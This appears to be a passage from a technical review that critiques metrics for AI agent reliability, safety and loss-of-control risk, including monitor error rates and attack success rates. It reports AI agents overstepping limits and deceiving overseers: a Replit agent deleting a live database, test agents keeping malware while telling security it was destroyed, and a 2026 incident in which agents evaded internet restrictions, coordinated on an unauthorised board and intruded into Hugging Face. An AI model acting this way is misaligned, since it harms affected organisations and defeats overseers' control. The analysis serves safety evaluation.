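| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time, money and tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
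| | Environment | Accuracy kept when tool and data formats change |
| | Paraphrase | Accuracy kept when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these qualities in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
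| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The two metrics for actions can differ considerably. Suppose an agent searches, reads and then edits in one run, but reads, searches and then edits in another. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for action types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, and each sequence has three steps, so the score for action order is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

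The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, averaged over resources such as cost and time. If this average ratio is one half, the score is 0.61.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone.

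### What five runs reveal about consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs have the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Four successes in five runs give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.6², or 0.36.

Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 60% of runs, but A always solves the same 60% of tasks, while B has a 60% chance on every task. A scores 1 for outcome consistency, and B's score would approach 0.04 with many runs. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of a set of repeated runs succeed. With five runs, this figure is 60% for A and 8% for B. An operator can also avoid giving A the tasks it fails, whereas B has a 40% chance of failing any task.

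An agent that fails in every run, for example by deleting the customer's booking each time, scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* reports that the model succeeded in 20.5% of its runs on τ-bench and scored 0.76 for outcome consistency.

The score is also biased upwards when there are few runs. Consider an agent whose success on every task depends on a fair coin:

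| Successes in five runs | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 31.25% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 62.5% |

Its expected score is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2, even though no agent could be less consistent. More generally, if C is the score that an agent would get from unlimited runs, its expected score from K independent runs is

C + (1 − C)/K

A coin-flip agent would therefore score 0.5 on average with two runs and 0.1 with ten, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. Multiplying the observed score by the number of runs, K, then subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 removes the bias. With five runs, this correction changes an observed average of 0.2 to 0, and 0.8 to 0.75.

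The Princeton researchers use the variance observed in their runs, without correcting it to estimate the variance of a wider population. According to Princeton University, the preprint applied this correction. For pass/fail data, it gave every task with both passes and failures a negative score, which the program then raised to zero. After other researchers pointed out the mistake, the team dropped the correction because they wanted to describe the runs they had seen, not estimate a hypothetical population.

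Leaving the score uncorrected is reasonable for describing past runs. However, the researchers also suggest that organisations set a minimum consistency score before deploying an agent, and that decision depends on how the agent will behave in future runs. A company that required an uncorrected score of 0.80 would accept agents whose long-run consistency is about 0.75.

The bias doesn't change the ranking of agents with five runs each, but it narrows the differences between their scores. Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 before the correction and from 0.44 to 0.84 after it.

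### Robustness as a ratio of accuracies

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If paraphrasing reduces accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

The ratio compares totals, so it can miss large changes in behaviour. An agent that solved only tasks 1 to 13 of τ-bench with the original wording and only tasks 14 to 26 with the paraphrases would score 1, even though rewording reversed the result of every task. Comparing results task by task would reveal this.

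Dividing by normal accuracy also favours agents that have little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for paraphrases on τ-bench and 0.98 for robustness overall. Princeton University's page *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, from an earlier edition of the tracker, lists an accuracy of 42.3% and a paraphrase score of 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures imply that the newer model solved about 31% of the reworded tasks, more than Claude 3 Haiku solved in any wording.

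Small differences in the ratio mean little on a benchmark this short. For an agent with 0.75 accuracy, one extra failure among the 26 tasks lowers the ratio by about 0.05. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones.

### Confidence that barely separates success from failure

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The Brier metric is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails has a squared error of 0.81 on that task.

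The agents' confidence answers contain little information, as a comparison with a constant answer shows. An agent that always gave the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy a, would have a Brier metric of 1 − a(1 − a), although its confidence could never distinguish the tasks it got wrong from those it got right. By the tracker's overall figures, only three of the 15 agents score better than such a constant answer would. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.81, while the constant answer would score 0.84. The comparison slightly favors the constant answer, which requires knowing the accuracy in advance.

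Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence scores would give about 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest score. An operator who sent only that agent's low-confidence work to human reviewers would miss many of its failures.

Calibration has improved much more. The average confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is closer to their real success rate, although the agents are still overconfident on τ-bench. An airline could use average confidence to estimate how many of its bookings will be wrong, but not to identify which ones to check.

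### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The researchers cite Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk for this formula. The formula keeps a probability and an average consequence, but merges the separate scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to list.

If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the maximum severity of 1, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits only minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, gets the same score if it does so in 4% of tasks. An agent that sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder can therefore score the same as one that occasionally deletes the company's database. For this reason, the researchers report safety separately, as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters.

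The severity scale makes the problem worse because it weights the worst violations only four times as heavily as the mildest. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10. Ratings above 8 count as 1, those above 5.5 and up to 8 count as 0.5, and those from 1.5 to 5.5 count as 0.25. GPT-4o is instructed to rate the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, so a privacy breach counts only twice as much as a minor failure.

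Recent models commit fewer violations, and incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common kind. The most accurate agent on the tracker complied with all the rules in 99% of tasks, compared with 67% for the least accurate. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the median harm score is 0.47, which corresponds to an average severity of 0.53, slightly worse than moderate.

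The overall reliability score can leave out frequent and severe rule violations. Claude 3 Haiku had an overall reliability of 0.70, yet on τ-bench it broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.7. Violations below the top severity band count for at most 0.5, so at least 40% of the tasks with violations must have included one in the top band.

### Two years of progress

Researchers at Princeton University conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but they do not rule out that other differences between the benchmarks explain the result.

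How the gains in accuracy and reliability compare depends partly on how they are measured. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, accuracy rises from 17% to 75% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The gain in reliability is much smaller in absolute terms, but the two are closer relative to the room for improvement, since failures fall by about 70% and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about 58%. Even weak agents have high reliability scores because they keep most of their accuracy under the disturbances tested and often fail consistently.

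Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more. Temperature settings may also contribute, since several of the largest models are reasoning models that ran at their default temperatures.

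On GAIA, harder tasks made resource use less predictable, and Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them. Robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty.

The results for the three disturbances were:

| Disturbance | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

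The researchers call sensitivity to paraphrases the main difference between models. In these overall figures, the range across models is about as wide for faults and changed formats, but most agents are near the maximum on those two tests, whereas paraphrases reduce every agent's accuracy. Some models also lose far more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench's airline tasks, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions, but on the open web it can start an entirely different search.

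A fault robustness score near 1 may mostly reflect an easy test, because so few faults reach the agent. The format changes are also limited and, as the researchers acknowledge, do not cover disruptions such as new versions of an external service. These results therefore do not establish that agents cope better with technical failures than with ordinary language.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

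The study's appendix addresses the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. The researchers agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

This reply is sound for outcome consistency but weaker for the overall score. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.88. Much of this correlation comes from predictability, because an agent that usually succeeds gets a good Brier score by being confident. The separate metrics are more informative than the total, because an agent can score well on one and badly on another. The agent with the best robustness score, 0.99, has the worst outcome consistency.

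The other objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may cope better with obstacles. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that conflict with their goals. That makes the scores more useful within one company, but two developers who report "reliability" may then be measuring different things.

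The researchers also acknowledge that they used only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and that another might produce different results. They add that a developer could improve the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of well-known failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to. They match this case to the metrics for harm severity and paraphrases, but they did not run either test on the agent as it was before the incident. The match shows that the metrics cover relevant kinds of failure, but not that a low score would have predicted this one.

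### Average disturbances and deliberate attacks

None of the disturbances in the Princeton tests is a deliberate attack, such as hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The researchers leave such attacks to future work. One of the τ-bench safety rules covers customers who talk an agent out of its policies, but the tests do not search for the wording most likely to succeed. Pan and colleagues recommend using paraphrases and timeouts to measure sensitivity to ordinary variation, and adversarial tests to find out whether someone can defeat the controls.

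Rare weaknesses barely change an agent's average accuracy, but an attacker can search for them. Suppose one paraphrase in a thousand makes an agent send a customer's data to a stranger. A test using five random paraphrases would include such a wording only 0.5% of the time. An attacker who could try a thousand paraphrases on a private copy of the agent would have a 63% chance of finding one, and could then use it repeatedly.

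The usual measure of worst-case robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make an agent do something its operator has forbidden. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of at least one success is:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
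| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But some tasks may resist every attack, so repeated failures can also be a sign that further attempts will fail. A test should therefore report the success rate per attempt, how many tasks an attacker eventually broke, and how many attempts it took.

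In Tjhay and colleagues' power-grid tests, the agent withstood most random measurement errors but not a learned attacker, which shows how far average-case and worst-case robustness can differ.

Biyani and colleagues tested language-model agents with planted stop requests and found attack success rates from 0% to 81%. The 0% result came from 32 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9% by the formula used for driver tests. The rates apply only to one fixed kind of request, and an attacker who rewrote the text after each failure might do better.

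Improving one kind of robustness can also weaken the other. For example, an agent that refused every oddly worded request would resist many attacks but do badly on paraphrases from hurried customers.

Average-case robustness shows how much accuracy an agent will lose under ordinary variation, provided the test resembles real use. That may be enough for an agent that reads only a company's own files and takes instructions from trusted staff. If an agent reads emails or web pages from strangers, the operator also needs to know whether someone can find an input that makes it do harm. Even a perfect measurement of that would not show how often people will attack, which depends on what they stand to gain.

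## Combining properties into a score that predicts loss of control

The Princeton researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines its measurements by multiplying them instead of averaging them, and the resulting score is meant to predict loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human or automated control and people can't easily regain it. Other proposals from 2026 calculate risk from a mathematical model of how an agent fails.

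### Three factors, multiplied

Some theories in criminology explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. Huang and colleagues measure three similar factors with 29 tasks:

- Misaligned motive (M) has ten tasks, on curiosity beyond the assigned work, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy.
- Harm-enabling capability (C) has eight, on working autonomously, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
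- Monitoring evasion (E) has eleven, on awareness of monitoring, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

Each task gives a number from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier. The researchers average the tasks into 13 aspects and the aspects into factors, then calculate

LoC = M × C × E

They use a product because they think loss of control needs all three factors at once. A capable model with bad motives stays controllable if the monitor always catches it, and an evasive model with little ability can't do much harm. Two invented models show the difference from an average:

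| Model | M | C | E | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.064 |

P looks riskier by the average, but Q's product is 13 times as high as P's. P's product is low because its measured evasion is near zero, so even a small error in that measurement can change the product a lot. If P's true evasion is 0.05, its product should be five times as high. This sensitivity is a problem because a model that is good at evasion might also hide that ability during the tests.

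In practice, averaging within each factor makes values near zero unlikely. The models scored 0.71 on average for awareness of monitoring, which makes up a fifth of E, so this adds about 0.14 to E even for a model that never conceals or sabotages anything. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, and since no factor can exceed 1, no factor can have been below 0.06. The validation therefore didn't include a factor near zero, the case that best justifies multiplying the factors. Huang and colleagues also don't report whether the product predicts failures better than an average would.

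A score of 0.1 does not mean a 10% risk, because the score multiplies average test results (M, C and E) rather than probabilities that are each conditional on the others. For example, Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases described below, although no model scored above 0.17.

Some of the tasks are also debatable. One curiosity task raises M when a model asks a clarifying question about an ambiguous request, which a careful assistant should often do.

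*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, argues that a composite score may rank models by overall safety but can't support claims about its components. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 have comparable scores that come from markedly different combinations of factors. An operator choosing between better monitoring and further training would need to know each factor separately.

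### Predicting simulated failures

Because waiting for a real loss of control would be unsafe, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in contained software environments. Each scenario has 20 cases that differ only in surface details, for a total of 400. In one scenario, an agent has to analyse a malware file and then destroy it. The agent fails if it keeps a copy while telling the security team that the file is gone. A case counts as a failure only if the agent performs the dangerous act and the monitor, GPT-4.1, fails to detect it.

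The researchers ran 13 models through every case. When they compared scores within a scenario, they used only the three aspects assigned to it.

| Comparison between scores and failure rates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 13 models, averaged over all scenarios | 0.84 |
| All 260 pairs of a model and a scenario | 0.57 |
| Agents extending their own abilities without permission | 0.51 |
| Agents attacking competing programs | 0.55 |
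| Agents hiding a second goal | 0.62 |
| Several agents evading restrictions together | 0.64 |

Predicting failure rates from a score that has a correlation of r with them reduces the typical error by a fraction 1 − √(1 − r²), compared with always guessing the average. The reduction is 46% for r = 0.84 but only 18% for r = 0.57. The score is therefore much better at ranking models overall than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

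Part of the difference is noise, because with 20 cases per pair, a failure rate of 30% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The score also can't distinguish between scenarios that share the same three aspects. For example, a model gets the same score for starting a harmful training run as for encrypting a company archive and demanding a ransom.

Thirteen models are also a small sample. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert r to

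z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. Here z is 1.22 and its standard error is 0.32. Converting the ends of the interval back gives a 95% range for the correlation of about 0.54 to 0.95.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the models are not independent. Five are Qwen models from Alibaba and two are from DeepSeek, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Counting each of the eight developers as a single observation would widen the range to about 0.33 to 0.97. Using the 260 pairs doesn't solve this problem, because they come from the same 13 models.

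### Where the prediction is circular

The failure rate is how often the agent performs the dangerous act multiplied by how often the monitor misses it. The score includes monitoring evasion, and some of the monitoring evasion tasks measure almost the same thing as the monitor's miss rate. Two of them measure how often an agent escapes detection while completing a risky task, and another measures how often a monitor accepts the agent's false explanation for a suspicious action.

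Suppose two models each perform the dangerous act in half of all cases, but the monitor misses 20% of the first model's acts and 80% of the second's. If a failure is a dangerous act that the monitor misses, their failure rates are 10% and 40%. A score could predict this entire difference from the monitor's miss rate alone, without measuring either model's inclination to do harm.

Including evasion in the definition of failure is reasonable, since an act that the monitor catches in time need not lead to loss of control. But the correlation would mean more if Huang and colleagues also reported separately how often the agent commits the act and how often the act evades the monitor. Motive and capability should predict the first rate, and the agent's ability to evade the monitor should predict the second.

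The failure rate also depends on the monitor. When the researchers told the monitor, GPT-4.1, that Qwen3.5-27B was especially good at deception and persuasion, Qwen's average failure rate fell from 32% to 30%. It fell from 48% to 37% in scenarios about competing programs and from 22% to 17% in scenarios about groups of agents. Because the overall average fell by only two points, failure rates in the other two domains must have risen by about four points on average. Warning the monitor about some forms of evasion may have made it worse at detecting others.

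The design of the scenarios introduces a second kind of circularity. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, all taken from the 13 aspects that they score. A failure with some other cause, such as an agent that misunderstands its instructions, has no scenario and so can't lower the correlation. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the list of scenarios is incomplete. Conversely, awareness of monitoring counts towards the score but is not assigned to any of the 20 scenarios.

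Some prompts also supply the motive. In the published malware example, a section on "Unauthorized Exploit Hoarding" in the agent's instructions tells it to put a copy in a hidden folder. An agent that does so may just be following a harmful instruction, so a high failure rate in this example is weak evidence that the agent has dangerous goals of its own.

The validation still has some value. Of the 29 tasks, 22 are questions or dialogues, whereas the scenarios involve agents using tools over many steps. The formula also has no weights that the researchers could have fitted to the 400 cases. The correlation therefore suggests that results on cheap tests give some information about results on longer, more expensive ones.

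A training experiment provides further evidence. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples of good behaviour for each of the three motives on which it had scored above 0.3. The model's failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives had the same effect but reduced general performance more, and training on only the highest-scoring motive lowered the rate to 28%. So changing what the M tasks measure can change how often the agent fails. However, the experiment didn't compare this training with the same amount of general safety training, which might have worked as well.

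### Whether capability explains the result

The score rises with general capability partly by design, because C includes the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A high correlation between the score and failures could therefore arise mainly because stronger models complete more of the harmful tasks.

Huang and colleagues have some evidence that, among the most capable models, the ranking by score no longer follows capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 had fairly low failure rates while Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising monitoring but much less likely to act against it.

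Comparing scenarios within one model is also useful, because the model's general capability stays the same. Across the 20 scenarios, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7. These correlations could still partly reflect the scenarios themselves, if those with high scores are easy for every model to fail.

Reasoning is harder to separate from motive. Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on misaligned motive when they reasoned before answering, but reasoning also generally made them more capable.

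A direct check would remove the effect of capability statistically, and Huang and colleagues don't report one. If a capability benchmark had a correlation of q with both the score and the failure rate, the remaining correlation would be

(0.84 − q²)/(1 − q²)

For q = 0.6 this is 0.75, which would be good evidence that the score adds something. For q = 0.85 it is 0.42, and with 13 models the 95% interval would include zero.

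This check matters because many safety tests correlate with capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls this a critical threat to validity, since developers could present gains in capability as gains in safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, reports correlations with capability among its firmest results. Its tests of validity on held-out data were the weakest because they had too little statistical power, and a sample of 13 models has the same problem.

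### Residual risk from a Markov chain

Huang and colleagues start from test results. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, start from a description of how a fault spreads, for example from corrupted data to a bad decision to a harmful action. They calculate the risk that remains after an operator adds controls:

R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

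F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily someone can exploit it (E meant evasion in the previous formula). S is the severity of the final outcome, A is how far the harm spreads, and K is how effective the controls are. An analyst assigns every term except K.

K is the ratio p₀/p, where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe within a chosen time under baseline controls and p is the chance with the new controls. Both chances come from a Markov chain, a model in which the agent moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The agent can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and each condition can be observable or unobservable. This gives twelve states, although the paper counts ten.

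The score includes a separate penalty for lack of observability, equal to a weight times the expected time the agent spends in a degraded state nobody can see. This is a more practical idea of observability than Kalman's because it measures how long problems stay hidden. But the analyst has to specify how quickly the agent moves between visible and hidden states, which operators usually don't know.

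Karim and colleagues apply the method to two invented systems over a period of 0.75 seconds. The baseline chances below follow from their values of K and p:

| | Warehouse robot | Bank's loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, baseline | 77% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe, with controls | 51% | 22% |
| K | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Severity × spread | 2.97 million | 1.13 million |
| Final score | 2.56 million | 0.97 million |

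A 22% chance of catastrophe in under a second is hardly realistic for an agent that processes loans, even if an attack has already begun. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are uncalibrated and recommend using them only for comparisons. But the comparison also depends on assigned values. The robot's score is 2.65 times the loan agent's, and the product of its severity and spread is 2.64 times the loan agent's. The other terms almost cancel, so the Markov chain has little effect on which system looks riskier.

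The observability penalty has even less effect. An agent can't spend more than 0.75 seconds in a hidden state during a 0.75-second period, so under the printed formula the penalty adds less than 1 to the loan agent's score of 966,412. The researchers say the penalty becomes important over several hours.

Another limitation of K is that it is a ratio, so controls that reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 40% have the same K as controls that reduce it from 2% to 1%. The analyst has to account for any difference in the starting risk through the terms they assign.

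Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of each system with uncertain inputs. The simulations show how this uncertainty affects the score, but they use the same model, so they can't test its assumptions about how real agents behave. Nobody has tested the method on recorded failures.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a related model that might be easier to estimate from data. Its states include the most sensitive data that an agent has accessed and whether its actions can be undone. Many of these facts appear in an agent's logs, so a company with enough recorded runs could count how often agents move from one state to another instead of guessing the rates.

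### A hidden risk level and imperfect monitors

Other researchers treat the risk level itself as hidden and use monitors to estimate it. The earlier monitor catches 75% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 1% of runs are dangerous, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 7% that a run it flags is dangerous. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the run, the probability rises to 36%, provided the two make independent errors. If the second monitor always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 7%.

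*Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a language model as the monitor. The hidden states are economic conditions that a risk manager defines in advance, and the model estimates the probability of each from what the agent observes. These estimates replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which are rarely known.

This substitution can give a badly wrong result if the language model has already accounted for how rare a condition is. In the example above, the model might correctly answer 7%. If the calculation treats that answer as new evidence and combines it with the original 1%, the result is below 0.1%, so an alarm would lower the estimated risk. The method therefore needs careful calibration.

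*CENTRY* (2026) notes that this approach infers only the condition of the environment for one deployed system. The paper proposes estimating hidden risk separately for each source, such as datasets, hardware and models, and adjusting the system in response.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, ask what guardrails can achieve when the monitors they depend on, called sentinels, are imperfect. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the extent of its impact, a formula adapted from credit risk. Like Huang and colleagues' score, this is a product of three factors, but its meaning is clearer because the first factor is a probability and the other two measure consequences.

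One of their results is that adding more sentinels can't reduce detection errors below a certain floor. A standard formula shows how such a floor can arise. If n monitors each have an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.37, but no number of them can reduce it below 0.3. Ten monitors built on the same language model may therefore be only slightly better than three.

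Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result, that no amount of monitoring while agents are running changes the probability of an irreversible system-wide event. For example, if such events occur at a constant rate of 1% per year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%, with or without monitoring. They conclude that only prevention works, such as reducing how many institutions depend on the same model.

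The proof depends mostly on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This is plausible for a fast cyberattack that spreads between institutions, but false for a bank transfer that the software holds until a person approves it. It is therefore useful for an operator to know which irreversible actions the system can delay. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that all their numbers are illustrative and that calibrating the model with real data is still the main open problem.

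### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A score with predictive validity should be higher for systems that later cause harm. The best-documented event for testing this is the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the internet access that led to the intrusion began on 8 July, during an internal evaluation, although some agents had already got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in May. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

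Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* cites the investigation's finding that about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

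No one published a warning based on any of the scores in this section. Huang and colleagues' 13 models include neither of the two involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity, and outsiders could not test it because OpenAI (2026) never intended to release it. Karim and colleagues applied their method only to invented systems, and Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative numbers.

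There also appear to be no published pre-attack values for the prototype's controllability, stability, consistency or monitorability. Biyani and colleagues tested how often GPT-5.6 Sol obeys a request to stop, but nobody has used their results to predict a break-in.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was the closest thing to an earlier warning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this identified the scenario two months in advance. However, the report recorded past behaviour and did not provide a score that could be checked against the outcome.

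Even if scores for these two models had existed, they would have been hard to compare with the event. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that an incident report describes a single course of events, while a benchmark gives a failure rate at a fixed step limit. Suppose an agent loses control in 10% of 30-step test runs. If the risk is the same at every step, it is about 0.35% per step, and 97% of 1,000-step runs would fail. If instead 10% of runs fail early and the rest never do, the failure rate at 1,000 steps is still 10%.

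The number of agents creates a similar problem. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of starting an attack, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. These agents also shared information, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. The largest group in Huang and colleagues' scenarios has three agents.

A retrospective test may still be possible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluations covered several models, and the prototype was the main one behind the incident. Researchers could fix a scoring procedure in advance, run it on all of these models and check whether the prototype scored worst. They would need OpenAI's cooperation, because it has deactivated and encrypted the prototype. METR wants outside experts to be able to run models involved in serious incidents. One success would be weak evidence,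 because with four models a score unrelated to risk would rank the prototype worst a quarter of the time.

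## Whether the properties are independent

Huang and colleagues multiply three factors to get one score. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing how its factors are related. Calling two properties independent can mean that one can hold without the other, that improving one doesn't make the other worse, or that their scores are unrelated across real agents. Two properties can be independent in one sense but not another. For example, height and weight are independent in the first sense, since a short person can be heavy, but not in the third, since taller people usually weigh more.

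### Whether one property can hold without another

In the two-state system from the background section, A = diag(−1, 2), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0). The coordinate x₂ grows without limit, no input reaches it and no output shows it. Changing one entry at a time repairs one property and leaves the other two as they were:

| Change | Controllable | Observable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
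| B = (1, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| C = (1, 1) | No | Yes | No |
| A = diag(−1, −2) | No | No | Yes |

With B = (1, 1), AB is (−1, 2). B and AB point in different directions, so the controllability matrix has rank 2 and the system is controllable. By the same arithmetic, C = (1, 1) makes it observable. Changing only the 2 in A to −2 makes both eigenvalues negative, so the system is stable, but the input still can't affect x₂ and the output still doesn't reveal it. Combining these changes gives all eight combinations of the three properties being present or absent, so none of controllability, observability and stability implies or excludes another.

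However, the tests share the matrix A. Changing the 2 to −1 instead of −2 would also make the system stable, but it would no longer be controllable with B = (1, 1). Both coordinates would decay at the same rate and receive the same input, so no input could affect the difference between them.

Robustness is less independent, because only a stable system has a margin against instability. But how fast the system settles doesn't determine the size of that margin. For example, diag(−1, −2) and the same matrix with 100 in its upper right corner both have eigenvalues −1 and −2, so the two systems eventually settle at the same rate. Diag(−1, −2) stays stable under any error smaller than 1, where the size of an error matrix is the most it can stretch a unit vector. In the altered system, an error d in the lower left corner makes the determinant 2 − 100d, so the system becomes unstable once d exceeds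 0.02. This happens because x₂ drives x₁ so strongly that even a weak effect of x₁ on x₂ creates destabilizing feedback.

Kalman's duality is consistent with the independence of controllability and observability because it relates two different systems. Transposing the matrix with columns B and AB gives a matrix with rows Bᵀ and BᵀAᵀ, which is the observability matrix of a system called the dual, with dynamics Aᵀ and output matrix Bᵀ. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its rank, so a system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable. Engineers can therefore use one proof or algorithm for both tests, but duality doesn't determine whether a controllable system is itself observable. With B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0), the system is controllable but not observable, and its dual is observable but not controllable.

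Observability and controllability must agree within one system only in special cases, such as when A is symmetric and C = Bᵀ. The sensor then reads the same combination of coordinates that the input pushes. The original two-state system has this form, which is why it fails both tests together. For an AI agent, reading and intervening are usually separate design choices. A company may keep full logs of an agent it can't interrupt, or have a stop button for an agent whose memory it can't read.

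### Whether improving one property costs another

Consider a lane-centring system that measures the car's position with a camera and steers against any deviation. Its loop gain L is the size of the correction for each unit of measured deviation. Two quantities describe the result:

S = 1/(1 + L)

T = L/(1 + L)

S is the share of a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that remains after the correction. T is the share of a camera error that ends up in the car's position. S and T always add up to 1.

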